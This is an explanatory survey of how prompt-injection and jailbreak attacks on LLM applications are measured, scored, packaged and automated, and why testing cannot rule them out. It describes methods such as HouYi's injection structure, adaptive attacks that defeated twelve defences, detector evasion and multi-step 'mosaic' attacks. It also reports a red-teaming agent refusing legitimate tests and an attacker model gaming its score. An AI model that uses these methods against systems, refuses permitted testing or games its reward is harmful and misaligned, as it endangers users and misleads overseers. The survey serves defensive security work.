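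FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes a better-matched comparison, in which testers ran the same attacks under the same conditions on four frontier models. They found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks against the two weakest models and none against the two strongest. This is good evidence that the models differ, but it doesn't show that the two strongest have no jailbreaks, just as 300 clean attempts don't show that p is zero.

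Readers often cannot check whether published success rates were calculated the same way. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers frequently leave the definition of success rate unclear and omit the calculation from their published code. Correcting this afterwards usually requires detailed logs of the experiment. A security team should therefore save the result of every attempt, with its scenario and the model version, so that it can recalculate the rate under another definition.

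### Release gates

A release gate is an automatic test that a new version must pass before it reaches users. The simplest gate blocks the release if any attack succeeds. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, a gate that makes 500 attempts will block an unchanged application about 39% of the time, because the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999^500.

A more tolerant gate might allow up to two successes. It produces fewer surprises but lets more vulnerable versions through:

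| True success rate | Any success blocks the release | Three or more successes block it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Blocks 39% of the time | Blocks 1% of the time |
| 0.5% | Blocks 92% of the time | Blocks 46% of the time |
| 1% | Blocks 99% of the time | Blocks 88% of the time |

Developers who see a gate fail at random may rerun it until it passes, which defeats the gate's purpose. A version with a true rate of 0.5% passes the strict gate only 8% of the time, but it has about a 35% chance of passing at least once in five runs.

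Chance also affects comparisons between an old version and a new one. If the old version fails 5 of 500 attempts and the new one fails 10, the new version looks twice as bad. But if both had a true failure rate of 1.5%, a gap at least this large would appear about a quarter of the time.

Existing tools leave most of these decisions to the team. Garak's FAIL works like the strict gate, though the tester can change the number of repeats. Promptfoo can also repeat every test, and a team can set a minimum pass rate for the run instead of relying on the tool's risk scores. The team also needs a rule for combining repeated results. Taking the majority is reasonable when testing whether an assistant usually writes good summaries, but it is a bad rule for security. An attack that works 30% of the time will succeed in six or more of ten repeats only about 5% of the time, so a majority rule would nearly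 always record a pass.

A sensible gate would treat severe and mild failures differently. If the oracle confirms that the assistant sent a payroll file to an outsider even once, a low average rate is no reason to ignore the breach. The team can rerun that attack, perhaps 50 times. If it succeeds 30 times, the team has found a scenario whose high success rate was hidden by an average of 0.1%. For milder failures, such as a rude reply, a threshold on the rate is more practical.

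In its draft scoring system for AI agents, OWASP recommends that a committee classify each agent as high, moderate or low risk. The classification determines how much testing the agent needs and whether senior managers must approve its release. OWASP sets no maximum attack success rate, which avoids false precision, but the committee still has to decide what to do about one successful attack in 500 trials.

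### How a rate becomes a severity

Security teams commonly rate software flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The score depends on factors such as whether an attacker needs an account and how much damage a successful attack does. CVSS has no field for a measured success rate. The closest metric is attack complexity, which is low when an attacker "can expect repeatable success", according to the copy of the definition on Docs.rs, a documentation site for software libraries. Complexity is high when the attacker has to get around security measures.

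Some conventional attacks are unreliable too. An attack on a race condition, for example, works only if one operation happens to finish before another. Version 3.1 of CVSS had a single metric for all such obstacles, and the security company Assured notes that scorers could disagree about when to apply it. Version 4.0 added a separate metric, attack requirements, which covers race conditions and unusual configurations. In an example from Checkmarx, an attacker who wins a race gains full control of a server. The attack complexity is low because there is no defence to get past, but the attack requirements are present. The flaw scores 9.2, which is critical, even though the attack may take many tries.

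A planted email that works once in 100 attempts is hard to classify because the model's random choice resembles a race condition, while its safety training resembles a security measure. OWASP's examples do not resolve this. It assigns low complexity to an injection that makes a coding agent infect internal systems, and high complexity to one that gradually changes an assistant's goal, partly because the latter takes trial and error. Neither example uses the attack requirements metric.

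OWASP's draft, the Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), starts from the CVSS score and raises it according to what the agent can do. Huang (2026) announced version 0.8 in March, in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. The formula is

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of ten factors / 10) × threat multiplier

The factors include the agent's autonomy, the power of its tools, how long it keeps memories, and its non-determinism, and each gets a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already use the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor runs from 1 for weak defences down to 0.67 for strong ones.

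In OWASP's example of the assistant whose goal gradually changes, the CVSS score is only 2.1 because the assistant merely gives inaccurate answers. The ten factors add up to 6.5, a demonstration exists and there are no effective defences. The uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or about 5.0, and adding it to the CVSS score gives a final score of 7.1, which is high. OWASP concludes that the developers should restrict the agent, for instance by shortening its memory, because patching the underlying flaw alone would barely reduce the risk.

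OWASP argues that assessors of AI agents need to consider probability instead of simple exploitability, but the formula doesn't include a measured probability. Its non-determinism factor is 0 for an agent that always behaves the same way and 1 for one that varies widely with weak safeguards. In the example, changing this factor from 1 to 0 lowers the score from 7.1 (high) to 6.3 (medium). An agent that falls for an attack every time could therefore score lower than one that falls for it once in 100 attempts, all else being equal. Unpredictable behaviour makes an agent harder to test and a repair harder to verify, which may justify a somewhat higher score. But a team that has measured the attack's success rate has better information than this factor provides.

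OWASP also warns against averaging AIVSS scores, because the scores only rank flaws. The step from 5 to 6 may not represent the same increase in risk as the step from 9 to 10. OWASP advises teams to treat scores within one band, such as 9.4 and 9.7, as equivalent.

A team can report the measured rate beside the severity score instead of merging them. For the email assistant, the team might report that a planted email can send out the payroll file, that each email has a 1% chance of working, and that somebody who sends 100 has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The number of attempts should reflect what the company's limits allow. A manager can see from these figures that blocking repeated attempts would help, but could not tell that from a score of 7.1 alone.

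The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a rating system for jailbreaks that separates severity from likelihood. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, assessors score a jailbreak from 0 to 3 on how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of cyberattack it supports, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. These scores combine into one rating from low to critical. A jailbreak that offers nothing beyond existing tools scores 0 for added ability, however easy it is to use. The same jailbreak may score differently in two years as other tools improve. The forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the draft before then.

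## Turning a finding into a reusable exploit

For another tester to reuse an attack, it must be packaged as something like a Metasploit module, because a success rate and a severity score only describe the finding. Most parts of a Metasploit module have counterparts in attacks on LLM applications, but some of those counterparts are weak.

### The parts of a module

Suppose a planted email can make the email assistant send the payroll file to an outsider. The tester wants to store this attack and run it, with permission, on other companies' assistants.

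| Part | In a Metasploit module | For the planted email | Where the comparison breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | A product and a range of versions | An assistant that reads outside mail, opens files and sends mail, and the model behind it | A company's own assistant has no published version to match |
| Precondition check | A safe test for the flaw | A harmless planted email that asks for a particular word in the summary | One failure may be chance, and a model that adds the word may still not send a file |
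| Exploit | Commands that trigger the flaw | Wording that makes the model treat the email as instructions | The wording that works depends on the system prompt, the employee's request and the other emails |
| Payload | Code that runs after the exploit | The attacker's task, such as sending the file | The model reads the wording and the task together, so a new task can spoil wording that worked |
| Session | An open connection for more commands | Usually none, so each new task needs a new email | An instruction saved in the assistant's memory comes closest, but the attacker may see no replies |
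| Reliability rank | One of seven grades | A success rate, with the model version and number of attempts | A model update can make the rate wrong overnight |

The payload problem matters most because it limits how freely testers can combine exploits and payloads. In AgentFuzz, for example, some prompts needed extra text before they could carry a real attack.

The comparison works much better if the assistant runs the model's Python without isolation. The prompt is then the exploit and the Python is the payload, which can open an ordinary session on the server that the attacker can use without the model.

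### Identifying a model by its answers

Nmap can often identify a program from its greeting, but *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) found that asking a model for its name is an unreliable way to identify it. Few models could name even the family they belong to, and a developer can put a false name in the system prompt. Some models identify themselves as a competitor's model, usually because their developers trained them on that model's output. OpenChat 3.5, for example, identified itself as ChatGPT.

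LLMmap, whose name alludes to Nmap, sends eight questions and examines how the application answers them. A useful question has two properties:

- Different models answer it differently.
- The same model answers it in much the same way under different system prompts and settings.

Some of the questions ask, for example, who created the model or when its training data ends. Some mix several languages, and others make a harmful request because models word their refusals differently. A false answer is still useful if the model gives it consistently.

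A small neural network then matches the answers to a model. The researchers trained it on simulated applications, 75 for each model, with varied system prompts and sampling settings. Some applications also retrieved documents or told the model to reason step by step. The test applications used settings that had not appeared in training.

LLMmap identified the right model among 42 versions 95.3% of the time, on average. Three questions were enough for about 90% accuracy, and asking more than eight added little. Accuracy was lowest for Llama 3 70B, at about 85%, because LLMmap confused it with versions that other developers had adapted from it.

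LLMmap can also store a signature for a new model without retraining the network, much as Nmap users can add fingerprints. It identified models left out of training with about 81% accuracy. This figure is more relevant to testers today because the 42 models all date from 2024 or earlier, though accuracy may be lower for newer models.

An application can try to hide which model it uses by replacing any answer that contains a model's name or a typical refusal. This defense cut LLMmap's accuracy by more than half, but the researchers recovered most of the loss by switching to other kinds of questions. Even randomly chosen everyday questions worked, though LLMmap needed more of them, and a company couldn't alter all its answers to those without ruining its own product.

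An attacker who knows which model an application uses can practise on it without alerting the application's owner, either by downloading it if its weights are open or by querying it through its vendor. Practising on the right model matters because GCG injections developed on a small open-weight model almost never worked on GPT-5. But knowing the model doesn't reveal the application's system prompt, tools or filters. LLMmap also needs the model's replies, which an attacker who can only email the assistant may never see.

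Testers can also identify the server software that runs the model. Julius, a tool from the security company Praetorian, recognises Ollama, vLLM, LiteLLM and more than 60 other services. This is closer to what Nmap does, and more useful for finding a ready-made exploit, because server software has version numbers and published flaws.

### HouYi's three components

In *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt at a general structure for prompt injection. They first tried known injection methods on ten commercial applications and had partial success with only two. Many applications treated the user's text as data to analyse. One, which helps people make decisions, rephrased the attack as a decision and listed its pros and cons. Other applications accepted or displayed only text in a fixed format, or timed out before the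 model had finished.

The researchers concluded that an injection has to break away from the application's task, much as SQL injection first closes the programmer's command and then adds its own. Their tool, HouYi, builds each injection from three components:

- The framework looks like normal input and keeps the output in a form that the application will display.
- The separator marks a break between the application's task and the text that follows. It may use formatting characters, a change of language, or a sentence that wraps up the first task and introduces another.
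- The disruptor contains the attacker's request.

HouYi sends the application ordinary questions from its documentation, and a language model infers the application's purpose and output format from the replies. HouYi then tests a framework and separator with a trivial question as the disruptor. If the attack fails, HouYi changes them. If it works, HouYi keeps the framework and separator and changes the disruptor, as a Metasploit user keeps an exploit and changes the payload.

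The researchers tried HouYi on 36 applications, making five attempts with each of five disruptors. They checked the results by hand and found 31 (86%) vulnerable. In 27 of the 31, every attempt with every applicable disruptor worked, so HouYi's disruptors were largely interchangeable in 2023. But in two applications that restricted the length and format of replies, disruptors that called for long answers worked only once in five attempts.

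Five applications resisted:

- Three used models specialised for tasks such as storytelling or customer service.
- One processed the model's output in several steps before displaying it.
- One combined a language model with a speech generator. Liu and colleagues suggest that a more carefully designed prompt might still work on it.

The count of 31 is generous because some disruptors only asked for a sorting program or a word at the end of the reply, which many chatbots would provide anyway. It also includes two chatbots for which the researchers had earlier dismissed similar results, because chatbots are meant to answer questions. The vendors' responses are better evidence. Ten confirmed the findings, and the developers of Writesonic, a writing assistant, confirmed that HouYi had extracted their system prompt.

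HouYi's attacker types directly into the application, so the study does not cover instructions planted in emails. The researchers also warned that some attacks might stop working as applications and models changed. The 86% figure therefore describes a group of applications in 2023, although Praetorian's *Introducing Augustus* cites it as "recent research" to show that testing is urgent.

### Is there an exploit framework now?

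Derczynski and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no framework existed for exploiting the catalogued weaknesses of AI applications, whereas testers of ordinary software had Metasploit. Garak did not provide one, because its runs produce only a score and a log, while a Metasploit exploit can give the tester control of the target.

Promptfoo now has a public database of attacks on language models. One entry, *Adaptive LLM Agent Jailbreak* (2025), describes planted instructions that an attacker revises to suit the target's defences. It includes an identification number, links to the research paper and examples, and advice on defence. A tester can learn about the attack from the entry, but still has to adapt the researchers' code and write the check and the payload. The entry lists only Llama 3 8B and Vicuna 7B as affected, so the owner of an email assistant can't tell from it whether the assistant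 is vulnerable.

Augustus, Praetorian's open-source tool, is easier to run. It is a single program that has more than 210 probes, connects to 28 model providers, and includes PAIR and TAP. Its design closely follows garak's. It reports each result as vulnerable or safe, so it is a scanner despite its many attacks. Walton wrote in September 2026 that even with such tools, testing language models was still "not exactly point-and-click".

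Metasploit now has modules for LLM software, and most of them attack ordinary flaws. Rapid7's *Langflow AI RCE* (2025) describes a module for Langflow, the program for building LLM applications. The module exploits the same kind of code-checking flaw that LLMSmith's developers had found. It targets versions before 1.3.0 and appeared five days after the flaw became public. A copy of its code on Vulners (2025) shows an automatic check and the rank "excellent", the highest of seven. It has every part of a conventional module because the attack is a web request and does not depend on a model's response.

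Other modules attack Ollama, which runs models on a user's own computer, and Flowise, another program for building LLM applications. One auxiliary module lists the models on an Ollama server, so a tester who can access the server doesn't need LLMmap's questions to identify them.

At least two modules do use prompt injection:

- Flowise has an agent for analysing tables that runs the model's Python without proper isolation. According to Rapid7, the module works on versions 1.3.0 to 3.0.13 and requires an access key with permission to create new applications.
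- For Langflow before version 1.8.0, the attacker submits a specially written workflow that contains Python, according to Rapid7 (2026).

Both attacks end with code running on a server, so the attacker can use the usual payloads and sessions. The attacker can also supply much of the application around the prompt, so the prompt's wording probably matters less than it would in a planted email.

The 2024 claim is therefore out of date for published products with known flaws, but it still largely holds for an assistant a company has built for itself. Garak and Augustus can supply attack prompts, and Metasploit can exploit a known version, but neither kind of tool has a ready-made module that checks an unfamiliar assistant, adapts the planted email and confirms that the file arrived.

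### Agents that choose the attack

Because an attack's wording has to suit its target, some researchers use an agent to select and adapt stored attacks. *RedAgent* (2024) found that each model and each harmful goal had its own weaknesses. Its agent discovered 290 new jailbreaks across six models and succeeded more than 90% of the time, with fewer than five queries on average.

*AutoRedTeamer* (2025) describes an agent that writes the code for new attacks, adds them to its toolbox and records which ones worked. Against GPT-4o, the agent did worse without this record. Against Llama 3.1 70B, combinations of attacks succeeded more often than single attacks.

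The agent in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) attacks other agents with a set of reusable "attack skills". It succeeded about 37% of the time on its first attempt, more than 85% within three rounds of revision and nearly 100% after ten. No single skill dominated. These skills are probably the closest equivalent to Metasploit's modules, except that a language model adapts them to the target, whereas a Metasploit user sets a module's options by hand. This makes the attack more flexible but harder to repeat exactly.

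### Dreadnode's three-hour test

In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) describe a commercial version of this idea from their security company, Dreadnode. The tester states a goal in plain language. An agent then picks from more than 45 attack methods, 450 ways of altering a prompt and 130 ways of scoring a reply, runs the attacks and writes the report.

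The agent was tested on Llama Scout, a mid-size open-weight model that Meta released in April 2025, with 68 goals that all involved harmful or biased content. It used TAP and a similar method that searches a graph, as well as Crescendo, which leads a conversation gradually from harmless questions to a harmful request. It also tried disguises such as role play, translation and base64. In about three hours, the agent carried out 674 attacks, with 7,727 attempts in total, and the tester wrote no code.

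The paper reports an attack success rate of 85%, but this figure appears to include refusals. Of the 674 attacks, 401 (59.5%) produced a full jailbreak, 20 produced partial compliance and 253 ended in refusal. The 85% matches the ratio of the 573 "findings" in the report to the 674 attacks. Only 421 attacks produced any compliance, so the other 152 findings must be refusals, and the paper rates exactly 152 findings as low severity. The 59.5% is therefore a better measure of how often the agent succeeded.

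The paper gives rates of 100% for Crescendo and the graph search, and 96% for TAP. These cannot average 85%, so the rates for individual methods must use a different definition from the average. They may count the goals that each method achieved at least once.

Even the 59.5% depends on an LLM judge. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 both wrote the attacks and judged the replies. Dreadnode's software lets a person correct the judge's errors, but Dheekonda and colleagues do not say how many verdicts anyone reviewed.

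The report's labels also need checking. The software assigns each finding to categories such as OWASP's based on the goal and type of attack, so the labels describe what the agent tried. It labelled these jailbreaks as prompt injection, even though the target was a bare model with no application instructions for an attacker to override. Because the test involved no application, it also does not show whether the agent could get an email assistant to send out a file.

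The claim that the agent reduces weeks of work to hours is plausible for setting up and running tests, which it did quickly. But the researchers did not time a human team on the same job or compare the agent's choice of attacks with an expert's, and they say a full assessment would take days. In *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, Dheekonda told Help Net Security that skilled people are still better at long chains of reasoning, context-dependent social engineering, and new kinds of attack.

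The agent sometimes refused to run tests. According to Dheekonda, the model that runs it may interpret a legitimate test as a harmful request, especially on subjects such as self-harm or chemical and biological weapons. Dreadnode chose Kimi to write and judge the attacks for this reason. Such refusals can leave gaps in a report where a failure would be most serious. A report should therefore list the tests the agent refused to run, so that readers don't mistake a missing test for a pass.

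### Disclosure and dual use

Security researchers usually report a flaw privately and give the vendor time to fix it before they publish. HouYi's developers reported the flaws to the vendor of every vulnerable application. They named only Notion, Parea and Writesonic, whose vendors had acknowledged the flaws and agreed to publication. LLMmap's developers avoided the need to notify vendors by testing only applications they had built themselves.

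Dreadnode published some of Llama Scout's harmful replies word for word, including malicious code and instructions for making dangerous chemicals. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that he had not coordinated this with Meta beforehand, and that the work was meant mainly to raise awareness and demonstrate the research. He had not checked whether later versions of the model resist the same attacks.

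Advance notice might have achieved less here than it does for ordinary software, because anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model and Meta could not have fixed the copies already in use. Meta could still have used the time to warn companies or prepare a safer version. The paper also did not need to print the replies in full, since describing each one and its severity would have supported the same conclusions.

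Tools that make testing easier also help attackers. Dheekonda argues that the attack methods are already public, so defenders gain more by using them first. He accepts that an agent makes it easier to combine and run those methods, which used to require programming skill. LLMmap's developers make a similar case for releasing their code, while insisting that users get permission from an application's owner. The argument is reasonable for companies that test regularly and fix what they find, but it offers little to those that do neither, because attackers can use the same tools on their applications.

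Agents can now work with conventional exploits too. Metasploit has a server that lets AI tools look up its modules and stored data, and in June 2026 Rapid7 (2026) announced a plugin that lets these tools assist a tester inside a running console. An agent that recognises an old version of Flowise could find the matching exploit as well as write its own prompts. According to Help Net Security, tools for detecting such agents are still underdeveloped, and an authorised test looks much like a real attack.

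## Where prompt-level attacks resist automation

An agent that recognises an old version of Flowise can look up a tested exploit. An agent attacking a company's own email assistant has to search for wording that works, and a failed search doesn't show that no such wording exists. Some of this difficulty comes from how language models process text, and some from the cost and weaknesses of today's tools.

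### A boundary that a tool can test

SQL, the language of database commands, has a grammar that determines where data ends and a command begins. A badly written website breaks this boundary by pasting a visitor's text into a command. A scanner can test for the fault by submitting a character that would end the data early. If the database reports a syntax error, it is probably reading the visitor's text as part of the command. A static analysis tool can look for the same fault by checking how the website's code builds each command.

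The fix, sending commands and data separately, is just as definite. A tester who confirms that every query does this has also covered malicious inputs that nobody has thought of yet.

A language model has no such boundary to test or restore. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C of the NCSC, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve the candidate, and the model receives it in the same text as the recruiter's instruction.

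David C accepts that marking the CV as data, or training the model to respect the marking, makes attacks harder. A scanner can measure how often the marking fails in a set of tests, but it cannot confirm that the marking will work on the next CV. Because nothing in current models enforces the marking, he thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection.

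### Limiting what an injection can do

David C proposes treating the model as a "confused deputy", a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges can trick into acting for them. Programmers can usually fix this flaw in conventional software, but he argues that a language model will always be confusable, so designers should use ordinary code to limit what it can do when an attack succeeds. If a company cannot accept the remaining risk, the task may not suit a language model.

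A simple rule from an online discussion is that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. An email assistant reading a stranger's email would have only the stranger's rights and could not open a payroll file. A tester can check this without clever wording by having the assistant read an outside email, then calling the payroll tool directly and confirming that the application refuses.

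The rule would also stop the assistant from doing some of its work, such as comparing a supplier's invoice with a confidential contract, because it would lose access to the contract as soon as it opened the invoice. A less restrictive design fixes the list of tool calls before the model reads any outside text. For the invoice, the list might be to fetch both documents, compare them and report to the employee. Planted text could not add an outgoing email to that list, though it might still make the assistant report that the totals agree when they don't. This design cannot handle a request such as "Please deal with the lawyer's email", because the right steps depend on what the email says.

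### Why no list of prompts is complete

David C warns against filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. A scanner's list of prompts has the same weakness. A ten-word sentence with three possible choices for each word has 59,049 versions, even without changes to the word order, the language or the surrounding story. The model probably treats most of these versions alike, so a sample is informative, but the tester cannot tell which untested versions it would treat differently.

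Research on image classifiers began with a much narrower problem than attacks on language models. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) describes the usual rules, under which an attacker could change each pixel only slightly, for instance by 8/255 of its range, and succeeded if the classifier gave the wrong label. Programs could use gradients to search the allowed changes and find more effective attacks than people could. Even so, a decade of work has not produced a reliable defence. Text attacks on language models have no comparable limit, and there is no formula for deciding whether an output is harmful.

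An attacker also needs only one technique that works. Suppose the email assistant always resists 33 of the 34 techniques in AutoPI's taxonomy, but the last one succeeds in half of all attempts. A scan that tries every technique equally often would report a success rate of about 1.5% per attempt, while an attacker who has found the working technique would succeed 50% of the time. Testing more techniques makes a tester more likely to find that weakness too, but only if somebody has already listed the technique.

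### A proof that a harmful prompt exists

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that, under certain assumptions, training that makes a behaviour rare without removing it leaves some prompt that brings it back. They describe the model as a mixture of two sources of text, one badly behaved and one well behaved:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

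P is the probability that the model gives to a piece of text, P₋ and P₊ are the probabilities under the bad and good components, and α is the weight of the bad component before anyone enters a prompt. Safety training makes α small. A prompt s then changes the balance:

odds of the bad component = α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)

Text that is much more typical of the bad component therefore shifts the model towards it. Suppose α is one in a million and each sentence of the prompt is 20 times as likely under the bad component as under the good one. After five sentences, the odds are about 3.2 to 1, so the bad component has 76% of the weight. After six, it has over 98%.

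For the general result, Wolf and colleagues score behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). They assume that the bad component's average score is never higher than some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. They also assume that each further sentence written by the bad component remains distinguishable from the good component's text, with an average log ratio of more than β. A prompt then exists that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, where ε can be as small as one likes. The number of sentences it needs is at most about

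(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

Prompt length depends on the logarithm of 1/α, so making the behaviour a thousand times rarer adds only 6.9/β sentences. In experiments with Llama models, the researchers estimated log 1/α at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. Even a log 1/α of 18 means the behaviour has a weight of about one in 66 million. With ε at 0.1, these ranges give a prompt of one to seven sentences.

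Some common precautions force the attacker to write a longer prompt but don't prevent the attack. If the application generates n replies and picks the best-behaved one, the attacker needs another (log n)/β sentences, which is less than one sentence for 100 replies when β is 5. If the application uses a fixed system prompt, the length of the attack must grow in proportion to the length of the system prompt.

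An experiment tested this on Llama 2 13B, using a copy trained to be disagreeable in place of the bad component. About three sentences from the copy made the original model disagreeable, or about four when the original had its default system prompt.

The proof does not apply if training removes a behaviour completely (α = 0), although no number of failed attacks could show that this has happened. It covers only the text that a model with fixed weights produces next, so a limit on input length might block the attack, and a missing permission could make it harmless. It also does not cover instructions that the application adds after the attacker's text, as some applications do after a retrieved email. Finally, disagreeableness is a personality trait with a recognisable style, and it is unknown whether sending a payroll file to a stranger comes from a similarly distinct component.

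Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, reach a related conclusion about output filters. If a user can have the model encode its reply in a way the filter does not know, any harmless-looking reply could be a forbidden one in disguise, so a filter that must stop every forbidden reply would have to stop every reply. The argument depends on the model being able to encode accurately, which is more plausible if it can run code. It applies to filters that judge what text means, not to a rule that the assistant may send mail only to approved addresses.

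### Twelve defences under attack

Neither proof shows how hard it is to break a real defence. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested this on 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. For most of these defences, the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, often against a fixed set of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each defence and ran them with large computing budgets.

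| How the defence works | Defence | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adds instructions or markings to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% for each |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Trains the model on attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | Every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Adds a separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | 90% or more for each |
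| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Runs a hidden test that an injection should disturb | Data Sentinel | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

The figures are not directly comparable because the researchers kept each defence's original kind of test where they could. For the agent defences, the rate is the share of AgentDojo scenarios that the attack broke at least once within 800 queries.

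Most of the agent results came from a search in which Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier injections, another model scored them from 1 to 10, and a program kept a varied pool of the best. For several other defences, the researchers trained an attacker by reinforcement learning and gave it the part of each defence's paper that explains the method. They checked the successful attacks by hand, which was sensible because one trained attacker had learned to raise its score by repeating the target phrase many times.

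Many injections, like VeriGrey's, presented the attacker's task as a necessary step in the user's task. This defeated Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Other injections got past detectors by resembling routine company policy. The MELON defence runs the agent a second time with a harmless summarising task and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls in both runs. The attacker evaded it with an instruction that applied only in the first run.

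Results also depended heavily on the model. With GPT-5 Mini, AgentDojo's standard fixed attack never succeeded, even without a defence. A new defence tested on this model with that attack would therefore get a perfect score even if it had no effect. The adaptive search broke 75% of scenarios on the undefended model, 47% with Spotlighting and 81% with Protect AI, all below the 90%-plus rates typical of the other models in the study. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini as well, but they did not test this.

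Some defences made attacks harder. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the PIGuard detector cut the attack success rate from 100% to 71% and raised the median number of queries before a success from 13 to 46. But the agent also completed fewer ordinary tasks, down from 74% to 39%. The researchers still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

These attackers could see the detectors' confidence scores, so they had more information than an outsider usually would. Nasr and colleagues were testing whether anyone could break a defence, not how often a typical criminal would. They also left out designs such as CaMeL, which plan an agent's actions before it reads untrusted text, because their attack could not have worked against these designs in most of the chosen scenarios. The study therefore provides strong evidence against relying on a model or detector to recognise attacks, but no evidence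 against restricting what the agent can do.

### People against programs

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants wrote injections, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and revised their text. At least one contestant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that the automated search also attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

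Up to several hundred people worked on each scenario, while the automated search had one attempt at each, and its results varied a great deal between runs. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

The success rates per submission are harder to interpret. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded against the detector PromptGuard, compared with 9.3% when the model had no defence. PromptGuard is very unlikely to have helped the attackers, so the difference more likely reflects who took part and how often they resubmitted shorter versions of an injection that already worked, since the contest rewarded brevity.

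Automation did better in an earlier, larger dataset. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on Crucible, a website for practising attacks on language models. Crucible belongs to Dreadnode, the security company that later built the red-teaming agent. Users who automated at least part of their work on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked entirely by hand.

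The gap does not measure the effect of automation alone. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones only 8. People who write a program for a challenge probably have more skill and patience than those who try a few prompts and leave. The researchers also had to infer who was using automation, partly from the number of requests. In just over half of the cases they classed as automated, the user had also worked by hand.

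Two of the successes show the strengths of automated and manual attacks. One program attacked a chatbot connected to a database and got the hidden data on its 614th attempt by slightly changing a table name, and few people would have continued that long. On another challenge, a person extracted a secret in 12 attempts by turning the request into a guessing game. Mulla and colleagues recommend having people find promising ideas and programs explore the variations.

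People may no longer have the advantage they had in Nasr and colleagues' contest. GPT-Red did far better than human attackers on scenarios from another contest, though it could test its drafts first and the contest had clearly defined goals, which suit a program.

### Goals, sequences and social context

Every Crucible challenge ends when the user obtains a secret string, so a program can detect success without any information about a business. An attacker's goal in a real company may have no such marker. Someone might want the email assistant to postpone a payment until a discount expires, or to tell one bidder that another has offered less. Postponing payments and answering bidders are ordinary tasks. A tool will not test for these attacks unless somebody who knows the business describes them and states the rule they break. As Rando and colleagues point out, a search program needs an objective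 it can calculate, and an LLM judge is an imperfect substitute.

Attacks made up of harmless steps cause another difficulty. Glukhov and colleagues describe "mosaic prompts", in which a user asks for parts of a forbidden result in separate conversations and then assembles them. Ransomware, for example, consists of functions that each have legitimate uses, so each request would look harmless to a filter that examines one conversation at a time.

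The email assistant could fail in a similar way over several weeks. One email asks it to correct a supplier's telephone number, a second to add another contact address, and a third to send the latest statement to everyone on the contact list. Each request looks routine, but together they lead the assistant to send the statement to an attacker. A tool could detect this only if it kept the contact list between tests and had a rule about who may receive statements.

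Finding such a sequence also takes a lot of computation. If the assistant has ten possible actions at each step, there are a million sequences of six steps. A good attacking program would skip most of them, but there might be little sign of progress before the last step. Monitoring the application in use may therefore catch attacks that a scan has missed. Glukhov and colleagues recommend access controls and user monitoring, and David C suggests logging failed tool calls, since attackers often need several tries to refine an attack.

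Attacks that rely on social context are hard to automate because a scanner usually lacks the facts that make a request believable. A convincing email might mention a real project, imitate the finance director's style and arrive on the evening before her holiday. Current models could write that email if a tester supplied the details. Rando and colleagues list social engineering and long conversations among the methods that automated search handled poorly, but their paper predates the strongest attackers of 2026. Testing is even harder when an employee has to approve the assistant's message, because the tester needs either a real employee or a realistic simulation of one.

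### Principle, cost and current tools

These difficulties call for different responses:

| Difficulty | Kind of limit | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of some prompts cannot rule out a failure on others | Principle | A restriction in ordinary code that holds for any wording |
| The model does not separate instructions from data | Principle, for current models | A different kind of model |
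| The tool does not know which actions would harm the company | Missing information | Written rules from people who know the business |
| Some attacks succeed rarely or need many steps | Cost | Cheaper test runs, or limits on what an attacker can attempt |
| The search repeats a few techniques or uses a weak attacker model | Current tools | Stronger and more varied attackers |

A finite set of tests cannot show that a large language model application has no vulnerabilities, just as it cannot show that ordinary software has no bugs. Developers of ordinary software can sometimes analyse the code and prove that a particular fault is impossible, but nobody can yet do that for a large language model's response to arbitrary text.

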